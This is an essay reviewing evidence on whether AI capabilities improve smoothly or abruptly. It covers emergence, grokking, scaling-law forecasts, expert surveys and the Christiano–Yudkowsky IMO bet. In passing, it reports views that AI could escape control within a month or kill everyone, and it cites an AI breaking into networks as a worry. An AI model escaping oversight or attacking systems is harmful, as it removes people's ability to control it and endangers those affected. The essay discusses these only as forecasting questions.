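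They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed by hand. That percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all results that used those two metrics. In a more direct test, they deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff they chose.

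Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. For six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation, because it did not predict when the scores would start to rise.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the smoother metrics, pointing out that one of them, the Brier score, can improve without any gain in knowledge. The score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives each option, so lower is better. On four-option questions with evenly distributed answers, a model that ignores the question scores 1.5 if it always puts full confidence in option A, but 0.75 if it gives every option a probability of 25%. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the 2024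 paper concludes that some abilities appear only once the training loss falls past a tipping point, and that using continuous metrics does not remove the tipping point.

Schaeffer and his co-authors claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were probably mirages, not that language models cannot have them. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think their work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

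### When only the whole task counts

Even where the choice of metric explains a sudden jump in scores, the jump may be real for people who use or fear the system. If an AI gets 18 of the 20 steps in an insurance claim right but the customer receives the wrong amount, the company gains little. Someone worried about an AI breaking into a computer network cares whether it gets in. For these purposes, the all-or-nothing score is the right one, and a smoother score is useful mainly as a warning.

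The quality of the warning depends on how precisely people can forecast the smooth quantity. Suppose developers expect their next model to be 95 per cent accurate per step, give or take two percentage points. Their forecast for its chance of success on the 20-step task runs from 23 to 54 per cent. They also need to know how many steps the task involves and whether the model can correct its own mistakes. If a model with 90 per cent accuracy per step learned to catch and repair half its errors, its chance of completing the task would triple, from 12 to 36 per cent.

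This resembles Fermi's reactor, where one measure jumped while another followed a straight line. The metric explanation suggests that AI researchers could sometimes find a similar line. It therefore supports the gradualists' claim that progress has smooth causes, but it also supports Yudkowsky's point that smooth causes can have abrupt effects.

It also requires the smooth quantity to improve fast. If the steps are independent, raising success on the whole task from 12 to 82 per cent means cutting the error rate per step to about a tenth of what it was. If that error rate fell as slowly as the reducible loss in a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, this would take about 20 successive tenfold increases in computing power, and the improvement would look gradual. Accuracy on particular skills must therefore sometimes improve much faster than the average loss, so even a perfect forecast of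 the loss would not show how fast those skills will improve.

### Grokking and hidden progress

Grokking is a sharp change during the training of a single network. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, with about 400,000 parameters, on arithmetic that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Their best-known example is division with the numbers 0 to 96. They trained the network on half of the possible problems and tested it on the other half.

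The network answered the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of solving problems outside the training set until 100,000 steps, and did not approach perfect accuracy on those until nearly a million. An ordinary researcher would have concluded long before then that the network had merely memorised its examples, and would have stopped training it.

The rise looks most sudden on a chart with a logarithmic time axis. Measured in training steps, it took up to nine times as long as the wait before it. Power and colleagues had also chosen settings that emphasised the delay. When they trained networks on more of the problems, accuracy on the training and test problems tended to rise together. Grokking shows that a network can be closer to a general solution than its test score suggests, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in large models.

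Nanda, Chan and colleagues, including Steinhardt, then looked inside a network that had grokked in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They had trained it to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible problems. They examined its parameters and worked out that it places each number at a point on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. It does this with a handful of waves of different frequencies.

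Knowing the method, the researchers could measure how much of it the network had learned at each stage. One measure was the network's loss with only the important frequencies kept, and the other was its loss with only those frequencies removed. Both showed continuous progress before the test accuracy rose. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually learned the general method while keeping the memorised answers, and finally discarded those answers. Test accuracy rose sharply during this last stage, after the network had learned the method.

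Nanda and colleagues present this as evidence that grokking results from gradual changes inside the network. But they found their measures by studying a network that had already learned the task. To use such measures as an early warning in a large model, researchers would need to recognise a partly formed method before they knew what it was for.

### Predicting scores from loss

If loss reliably predicted task scores, developers could use scaling laws to foresee a new model's abilities. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39 per cent), scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The other 28 (61 per cent) were unpredictable, but only some of them showed sudden gains. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically or showed no trend.

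The results also depended on details of the experiment. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and at least three gave different results there. Scores on a test of common sense, for instance, went up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in the other.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more optimistic. They ran 130 experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. Instead of going through the loss, they related accuracy directly to computing power:

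−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. C is computing power, and A and α are numbers fitted to each benchmark. Each time the right-hand side halves, accuracy rises to its square root, so repeated halvings would take a model from 1 per cent to 10, 32, 56 and then 75 per cent. The formula has the same mathematical form as the metric explanation. If one task needs 20 times as many independent steps as another, its A is 20 times as large, and its accuracy stays near zero for longer as C grows.

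Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller training runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The average error was about two percentage points, and the largest, on a set of school mathematics problems, was 5.6. This result supports people who expect smooth progress. But the researchers left runs that scored less than five points above chance out of the fit, because those results were too noisy. The method therefore works once an ability has begun to show, but offers little help with a task that every existing model fails, which is where a surprise would matter most.

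The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. The Apple researchers used similar training recipes throughout and tested on a dozen well-known benchmarks, while Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at a broader set of tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task scores as a challenge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that further training after the main run can change the scores substantially, even though the computing power spent on the main run stays the same.

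Loss is better at showing which models will have similar abilities. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), results from different model sizes and ways of stretching limited data all fell on a single curve relating loss to performance. For tasks on which small models scored close to chance, the study measured how well they predicted the correct answer instead of how often they gave it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models with the same loss and training data have similar abilities, even when those abilities are hard to predict.

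A company that is catching up can therefore learn a lot from the loss, because somebody has already built a model at that level. The leading company has no such model to study, so its researchers may know almost exactly what loss their next model will reach without knowing what it will be able to do.

### Differences between training runs

Most scaling charts show one training run at each size, so chance can make the chart look smooth or abrupt. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the order of its examples. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers well and one that could not.

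The probability of success mostly rose gradually with network size. Suppose 30 per cent of runs succeed at one size and 60 per cent at the next. A laboratory that trains one network of each size has a 42 per cent chance of seeing the ability appear and a 12 per cent chance of seeing it disappear. It can therefore see an abrupt change even though the average success rate rises smoothly.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers in 80 random ways and continued training it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some versions learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others scored near zero. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so it was not caused by accuracy's all-or-nothing scoring. A model three times as large learned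 the format every time.

This supports parts of both views. The jumps are real in individual models, but the underlying probability usually changes gradually. In one case the probability also changed abruptly. Networks with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, while some with more layers did. Repeating a large training run 80 times would be far too expensive, so the evidence comes from small or partly reset models, and a developer of the largest models sees the result of only one run.

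Trying too few training settings can also hide a smooth trend. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying the hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher chooses before training. When they tried only four combinations at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 16 they still could not estimate one reliably, with 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

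Machine-learning training can therefore teach researchers different lessons depending on their budget. A student who tries a few settings on small models may see mostly irregular results, while a researcher at a large company sees smooth curves. If experience shapes expectations, belief in gradual progress should be more common among people who have trained large models than among machine-learning researchers in general.

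### Abilities gained by trial and reward

The metric explanation fits less well when developers train a model by reinforcement learning. Researchers usually choose a metric after training a language model, so the choice doesn't affect the model. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from the score, so an all-or-nothing reward based only on the final answer changes the course of training.

In the 20-step task, a model that gets half its steps right succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it makes 1,000 attempts before each parameter update, it almost never receives a reward and has nothing useful to learn from. At 70 per cent accuracy per step, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, at 80 per cent about 12 times, and at 90 per cent about 122 times. Each improvement produces more rewards, which make the next improvement easier.

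*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports this pattern in models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, on programming puzzles and on code that simulates bouncing balls. Performance stayed low for a long time, then rose abruptly. In one case, further training eventually made performance collapse. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically for a mixture of shorter and longer tasks. The model masters the shorter tasks first, and at each longer length it earns almost no reward for a while before the reward rises rapidly.

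These results are a problem for the argument that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first. Two teams could use the same model and method, but if one stopped training just before the rise, its system would be nearly useless at a task the other team's system had mastered. The less-trained version would exist, but it would give people little warning of the ability that more training would produce.

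How abrupt this looks across many tasks depends on the mix of task lengths. If a model trains on tasks of 10, 11 and 12 steps, mastering one length brings it close to mastering the next, so the longest task it can complete grows by small amounts. If the tasks have 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, the gains are larger and come after longer waits. Developers who want fewer surprises can add tasks of intermediate length, or reward partial progress if they can tell which partial solutions are on the right track.

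## Do researchers with different training hold different views?

Interviews from 2025 suggest that machine-learning researchers in different workplaces disagree about whether AI progress will be smooth. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report that researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path of small steps toward AI that can do AI research. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. This is evidence against the idea that working in machine learning teaches people to expect smooth progress, because if it did, the two groups should mostly agree.

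### The same field, different workplaces

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August or September 2025. Seven had written papers on AI-assisted research or on self-improving AI. Eight came from conference workshops, and the other ten came through recommendations and professional contacts. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies (in this study, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors. The other five worked at other technology companies, a start-up or nonprofits.

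The interviewers asked whether there was already a fairly clear, continuous path to automated AI research or whether large obstacles remained. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path. Academics were more divided, and several named major obstacles. One doctoral student thought that language models could not produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. Former company researchers gave mixed answers, while people at nonprofits and in the rest of the industry mostly expected major obstacles. One exception to the pattern was a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work through an enormous search over ways of building and training models.

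These answers cover only whether progress will be continuous up to the point where AI can do AI research. Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same route, from coding assistants to systems that do research by themselves, but they disagreed much more about what would happen after that.

The two groups also do not match the two sides of the older dispute. Yudkowsky argued that a missing insight could make powerful AI arrive suddenly. Academics more often thought an insight was missing, but they were also more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers more often expected small steps, but they regularly discussed an intelligence explosion at work. One of them compared self-improving AI to an event horizon, beyond which nothing is visible. Another complained that people imagine something that isn't happening today but that somebody will one day get working, whereas the change looked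 much more gradual from inside a company.

Most of the participants were AI researchers, so the interviews fit poorly with the simplest version of the hypothesis, that a machine-learning education is enough to make someone expect incremental progress. The interviews fit better with a narrower version, that the expectation comes from working with the very large training runs at frontier companies.

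The four former employees are a small test of this narrower version. They had worked at the same companies, yet their views were mixed. The expectation may depend on where people now work as well as on what they have seen. Or people who doubt that the path is clear may be more likely to leave. Four people are too few to show which explanation is right.

### How the participants explained the difference

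A former company researcher attributed it mainly to first-hand experience. People inside the companies remember what AI systems were like two and four years ago, as well as arguments against further progress that turned out to be false.

One company researcher relied on a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, using the time a skilled person would need. The researcher thought this length had been doubling about every four months since 2024 and would reach 40 hours after perhaps five more doublings, or 20 months. This reasoning fits the hypothesis about how machine-learning researchers think. But extending a curve is evidently compatible with expecting a sudden change, since the same researcher also argued that human time will stop limiting progress once models can judge their own answers well enough.

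Academic participants described a culture of scepticism. AI has a long history of broken promises, and peer review rewards criticism. A professor said academics who do not criticise seem to know too little, and a doctoral student said anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Participants at the companies, by contrast, said their leaders encouraged people to discuss the idea. Two people with the same degree could therefore come to hold different views just because they hear different arguments at work. Some of the difference may also reflect what people feel able to say, although the interviews were anonymous.

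Participants who knew researchers in China reported widespread doubt there about an intelligence explosion, and several Europeans described a similar attitude in Germany and the United Kingdom. The evidence is thin, but it also suggests that people can learn the same techniques and draw different conclusions about where those techniques will lead.

Self-selection could produce the whole difference between companies and universities. Participants at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 academics see a clear path, and the companies hire 60 of those 300 but only 35 of the other 700. Without anyone changing their mind, 63 per cent of those hired would see a clear path, compared with 27 per cent of those who stayed. More sceptical participants said that companies depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will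 do.

The sample makes these explanations hard to test. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and many already worked on the subject. One doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers ever think about it. The academics in the study may therefore take automated research more seriously than academics in general, which would make the true gap wider than the one in the interviews. But the groups are also small enough for chance to matter. For example, if six of seven company researchers and four of nine academics saw a clear path, the difference would look large, but a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear about 12 per cent of the time even if workplace made no difference.

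The researchers' method of classifying the answers is also a weakness. The first author alone read the transcripts and identified their themes, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. For the charts, including the one on how clear the path is, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude to sort the transcripts into categories. Their published example prompt, for a question about releasing models, included the type of organisation the participant worked for. If the prompt about the path did too, Claude might have classified ambiguous answers to match the views usually associated with that type of organisation.

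### Surveys of AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, earlier surveyed 111 people, about a tenth of those who received the questionnaire. All had taken graduate courses in machine learning, published research or worked in the field for at least a year, so the survey had no comparison group without technical experience. In one question, Field asked whether existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

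Only 27 per cent agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. The item does not measure continuity, because progress could jump with existing methods or be smooth with a series of new ones. Still, anyone who expects present systems to grow gradually into AGI should agree with it. The group that agreed most was slightly less familiar with technical machine-learning concepts than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if the hypothesis were true.

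This comparison is fragile. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. All nine of their published averages are exact sevenths, which suggests that each average covers only seven people. If one person in a group of seven changed their answer from 5 to 1, the average would fall by 0.57. The industry group probably included few people from frontier companies, which may be why it was much more sceptical than the company researchers in the later interviews.

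Field also gave each respondent a short text about AI and asked what seemed implausible in it. One complained of naive extrapolation from a graph and said that anyone who could predict the future from trends would be rich from the stock market. Another compared the reasoning to the old claim that computers will match human intelligence once a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons. Some people with machine-learning experience therefore distrust extrapolation from trends. The texts changed respondents' opinions only slightly, as Kulveit would have predicted, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether someone can be persuaded.

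AI Impacts has run much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares results from 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had recently published in leading AI venues. Respondents were asked to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to say what would happen next.

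Asked about an argument that AI research by AI would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, the median respondent gave it an even chance of being broadly correct. The median chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster was 20 per cent two years after human-level AI and 80 per cent after 30 years. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession was 10 per cent after two years and 60 per cent after 30. All of these questions concern how fast progress would be, not whether it would be continuous.

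Except for the last figure, which was 50 per cent in 2016, the medians were the same in all three surveys. ChatGPT was released between the second and third, and the date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Watching AI improve apparently changed when they expected it to reach human level much more than how fast they expected it to improve afterwards. However, the answer "even chance" covered everything from 41 to 60 per cent, so it could hide a smaller change in how fast they expected AI to improve.

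The surveys also covered progress in respondents' own areas of AI. In 2023, 60 per cent said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17 per cent said the first half. Most therefore seem to have experienced acceleration more than a steady pace. Acceleration can be smooth, so this does not favour either side on continuity.

Grace and colleagues discuss where respondents studied, but no other difference in education. In all three surveys, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. This comparison doesn't cover what they studied, and everyone surveyed was already publishing AI research.

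The answers also depended heavily on the wording. In 2023, respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do all tasks by 2047, but all occupations only by 2116. Comparing people with different training would mean little unless everyone answered the same question.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks people in different professions the same questions through its expert panel, LEAP, which includes 76 computer scientists and 68 economists. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. If years of work on learning systems gave computer scientists an unusual view of the future, their answers would probably differ from those of economists. But the panel's report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), is about AI's future capabilities, adoption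 and effects. Two people can agree on all of these for 2030 and still disagree about whether a jump will come later.

Broad professional groups can also hide a difference between employers. Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts worked for five leading AI companies. If 60 per cent of those 20 expected smooth progress and 40 per cent of the other 56 did, the overall industry figure would be 45 per cent, close to the figure for everyone else.

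### People who work on AI risk

The change of view that needs explaining took place among people concerned about AI risk, a small minority of AI researchers. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Four thought a very rapid takeoff likely and one unlikely. The other twelve may not have discussed it, since the conversations varied.

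David Krueger, a professor at the machine-learning institute Mila who later co-wrote the interview study of companies and academics, saw AI's ability to do AI research as a critical threshold. He found it highly plausible that the world could go from a largely unchanged status quo to out-of-control superhuman AI in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra also stressed this threshold, but expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. Krueger's case shows that someone with a career in machine learning can expect a very abrupt transition.

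McLean's interviews also show that people without a theorist's background can doubt that present methods will be enough. Seven respondents thought the first human-level AI would be broadly similar to current language models, and four thought it would be quite different. One of the four was Adam Gleave, who in 2019 had called discontinuities extremely unlikely. He pointed out that developers would eventually run out of training data. Daniel Filan noted that many people had once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, and suspected that they were now making the same mistake with language models.

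McLean tried to include people with varied backgrounds and opinions but could not arrange an interview with anyone from MIRI. A reader commenting on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, the LessWrong version of the study, objected that most participants worked for AI companies, Open Philanthropy, or its allies and grantees. Comparing earlier entrants with newcomers would require more participants from the groups the study missed.

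AE Studio, which itself works on AI alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024, mostly through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that only about 40 per cent had been involved for two years or more, so roughly 75 of the 125 must have arrived since 2022, too late to have influenced opinion in 2018. It reports no question about whether AI progress will be smooth and no comparison by academic degree, but AE Studio released the anonymised answers for others to analyse.

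Most respondents to AE Studio's survey did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought that most of their colleagues did. If researchers misjudge what their community believes now, they may also misremember how its beliefs changed years ago, and much of the evidence that the gradual view became more common consists of such memories. AE Studio also found that it could predict researchers' opinions on alignment from their personality and moral values significantly better than chance. This somewhat supports the idea that temperament influences opinion, though a link with opinions on pausing AI or on research priorities may not extend to opinions on whether AI progress will be continuous.

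In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) used ethnography to study how the AI safety community forms and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They asked how the community sustains itself, not whether members with different degrees disagree about takeoff.

Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, and follows online debates about AI. The student later takes a job building language models and reads papers from the same forums in the evenings. Ahmed and colleagues say many real people have followed a similar path. A headcount would class such a person as a newcomer trained in machine learning, even though they would have met the case for a sudden takeoff years before training a large model.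 People can therefore bring expectations about AI from the community into machine learning, as well as the other way.

*From Paperclips to Bombs*, an essay on the history of AI risk debates, reports that 56.5 per cent of members of LessWrong, a rationalist forum, work in computing. That work may not involve training neural networks, but the figure makes it harder to divide people neatly into rationalists and technical researchers.

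Training may have more influence on which arguments people will consider. Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers in 2022 and, according to Field, noticed that those in machine learning preferred technical material by others in their field to more philosophical writing. Newcomers with such tastes might have read "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and skipped the thought experiments about evolution and paperclips. They could have come to hold the gradual view mainly because they had never seriously considered the alternative.

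### Training, employer and year of entry

None of these studies compares people with different degrees on a single question about continuity.

| Study | Background reported | Closest question to continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Field and colleagues (2026) | Workplace and job | Is the path to automated AI research clear and continuous? |
| Field (2025) | Type of work, years in machine learning | Can existing methods produce AGI? |
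| Grace and colleagues | Region of first degree, area of AI | How fast will progress be after human-level AI? |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Profession | What will AI be able to do, and when? |
| McLean | No breakdown by training | Is a very rapid takeoff likely? (some interviews) |
| AE Studio | Role, time in the field | Will there be AGI within five years? |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Community practices, not individual education | None |

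Even a survey that asked researchers about both their training and their views would be hard to interpret, because training is correlated with other things that might shape opinion, such as where people work. Suppose 80 of 100 people with a machine-learning doctorate work at AI companies, but only 20 of 100 people without one do. Suppose also that 70 per cent of company staff expect continuity, compared with 40 per cent of people elsewhere, whatever their degrees. Then 64 per cent of people with the doctorate and 46 per cent of those without it would expect continuity, even though the degree made no difference among company staff or among people elsewhere.

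Comparing only people with the same employer can hide an indirect effect of training. A doctorate may have got people hired, and the job may then have changed their minds. Whether to adjust for employer depends on whether the hypothesis is about what people learn as students or about everything that follows from their choice of field.

The work researchers do may affect their views separately from their training or employer. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that mainstream AI research concentrates on average performance, while alignment research has to rule out rare and severe failures. Two people with the same doctorate and employer could therefore examine the same model, one to raise its average score and the other to find the cases where it fails badly. The second would see far more surprises. Navaie does not measure researchers' expectations,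 but this difference in experience could naturally lead them to diverge.

The effect of the year someone entered the field is harder to isolate. Someone who entered machine learning in 2012 watched AlexNet transform the field, while someone who entered in 2021 could read about scaling laws from the start. In a survey taken in 2026, the first person would also have nine more years of experience, and either difference could explain a disagreement. Comparing their opinions five years after each started would equalize their experience, but the answers would then date from 2017 and 2026, and AI systems changed greatly between those years. Without further assumptions, no survey can fully separate the effects of the year people entered, their experience and the state of AI when they answer.

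A better study would survey people before they are trained. Some courses that teach machine learning to mathematicians, philosophers and economists have more qualified applicants than places. The organisers could ask all of these applicants whether they expect AI progress to be continuous, choose among them by lottery, and ask everyone again one and three years later. Because the lottery would decide who was trained, a lasting difference between the groups would be good evidence of the training's effect. The questions would have to separate continuity from how fast AI will progress and when it will reach particular milestones. For example, the organisers could ask how likely it is that, a year before an AI can first run a company, AI systems will be able to do almost none of that work.

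Such a study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, at the usual significance level, if 50 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other expected continuity. If the shares were 50 and 70 per cent, about 90 people in each group would be enough.

A study can't randomly assign researchers to employers, but it could follow people who change jobs. If academics who later join AI companies already see a clear path before they apply, self-selection explains at least part of the gap. If their opinions change only after they arrive, something about the workplace is probably responsible. LEAP already surveys its members every month and asked about timelines again in spring 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes. Adding questions about degrees, year of entry and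 the continuity of AI progress would be an inexpensive first step.

Results from today's students would still be only indirect evidence about the people who joined the debate between 2015 and 2018. The best remaining source on that group is probably what they wrote at the time. Some people discussed takeoff on LessWrong or its predecessors both before and after they studied machine learning. Several readers could independently rate how strongly each comment's author expected continuity, without seeing the date or the author's name and education. There may be only a few dozen such people, and those who kept posting may not be typical. But if their views changed consistently after they began training models, and there was no similar change among people who posted over the same years without studying machine learning, that would be much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than any existing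 survey can provide.

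## Whose forecasts came closer?

In November 2021 Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on almost any question about AI, science or technology. He thought that anyone who expected sudden jumps ought to make different forecasts about ordinary events too. He wanted those forecasts on record so that the two would not both conclude five years later that they had been right. The five years are now over, and few forecasts from the exchange were precise enough to score, but several larger contests from the same period also provide evidence.

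### The search for a bet

Yudkowsky thought the two views agreed about the near future. He expected business as usual until a sharp end, while Christiano expected smooth growth throughout, and until then both would forecast by extending straight lines. Christiano replied that, if so, Yudkowsky could not later cite the state of the world as support for his view.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also cared about forecasting different things. Christiano was willing to forecast revenue, jobs and benchmark scores. He guessed that machine translation earned about $100 million a year and would grow more like twofold than tenfold annually. Yudkowsky had little interest in revenue and cared more about what AI would suddenly become able to do, which is harder to define in advance.

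Yudkowsky expected more surprises than Christiano did, but could not say which ones. He found it hard to name any event to which he would give 75 per cent and Christiano 25. Christiano suggested collecting several less likely events. For example, Yudkowsky might give each of five events a 20 per cent chance and Christiano might give each 5 per cent. If none happens, Christiano's forecasts gave that outcome (0.95/0.80)^5, or about 2.4, times the probability that Yudkowsky's did. If exactly one happens, Yudkowsky's forecasts gave that outcome about twice the probability that Christiano's did. Both ratios are small, so it would take many such events to show with much confidence whose forecasts were better.

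They found one event to forecast, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. A gold medal usually requires solving four or five of the six problems. Yudkowsky suspected that automated theorem-proving needed only one good trick to leap ahead, as computer Go had before AlphaGo. He would not have been surprised by striking headlines in 2023 and a gold in 2024. Christiano put the chance of a gold in 2024 at about 1 per cent. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a gold by 2025 at 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. After looking at old problems and medal thresholds, Christiano revised his forecast to 8 per cent for a gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

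In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) calculated how much the result should change an observer's view of the two forecasters. Under a standard rule, a forecaster gains log₂(p/q) bits over a rival, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and q is the rival's. Yudkowsky gave a gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, from a gold. That doubles the weight an observer should give his views relative to Christiano's. Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit, if there were no gold. One reader thought a doubling was far too much for a question that neither man had studied closely, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to hardly update at all.

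Another commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and put the probability above 16 per cent. This made Christiano uneasy, although he guessed that most AI academics would side with him. If the commenter was right, practical experience led people to expect faster progress than Christiano, the leading gradualist, did, but it did not necessarily make them doubt that progress would be continuous.

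### Gold in July 2025

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet, wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and used a general method instead of one built for the task. Google DeepMind reported the same score two days later.

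Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore the better one, though some doubt remained about the terms. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano argued that the AI had to exist before the contest, whereas both men had earlier referred to the end of 2025. But both had thought a gold unlikely, and even under Christiano's generous rule, an observer who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight.

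The way AI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad looks more like what Christiano expected. A slightly worse version came first. In 2024, a year before the gold, a DeepMind system scored 28 points, one short of gold, though it took up to three days on some problems. Two companies then reached gold within days of each other, so neither was far ahead.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests. He counted the sixth problem as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and the third was combinatorics. In those cases he counted the third. By that rule the hardest problem was the third in 2024 and the sixth in 2025, and the companies' systems failed on both. The definition helped him, because in 2024 DeepMind's system solved the sixth problem, which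 nearly all the human contestants failed to solve.

He had written beforehand that a gold might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, so he would have learned mainly that powerful AI was closer. He certainly underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. In 2021 his median guess, given with almost no thought, was that in five years automated provers would solve 10 per cent of the problems shortlisted for the Olympiad, excluding geometry and a class of inequalities. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November 2026, five years later almost to the week, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models.

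Yudkowsky also made poor forecasts. He had very tentatively guessed that AI would kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars, but companies now sell rides in driverless taxis.

### Scores that came years early

In August 2021 Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest on several benchmarks, with cash prizes. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best system then scored 6.9 per cent. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was 12.7 per cent, but the actual score was 50.3. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, they forecast 57.1 per cent and the best system reached 67.5. Progress was slower than they expected only in classifying images altered to fool the system.

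The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50 per cent in 2025, so the result came about three years early. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high. He had helped create the benchmark, and its creators had written that succeeding on it by making models larger would be impractical if the trends they saw continued.

On the public leaderboard, the score rose from about 7 to 50 per cent within a year. Google's results for the winning system, Minerva, look less abrupt. The version with 8 billion parameters scored about 14 per cent, the one with 62 billion about 28, and the one with 540 billion about 34. The largest version reached 50 per cent when Google had it answer each question many times and took its most common answer. Google had combined a large model, a lot of mathematical text and a voting procedure, none of which was a radical idea. An outsider extrapolating from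 the old scores could not have known that all three were about to be combined.

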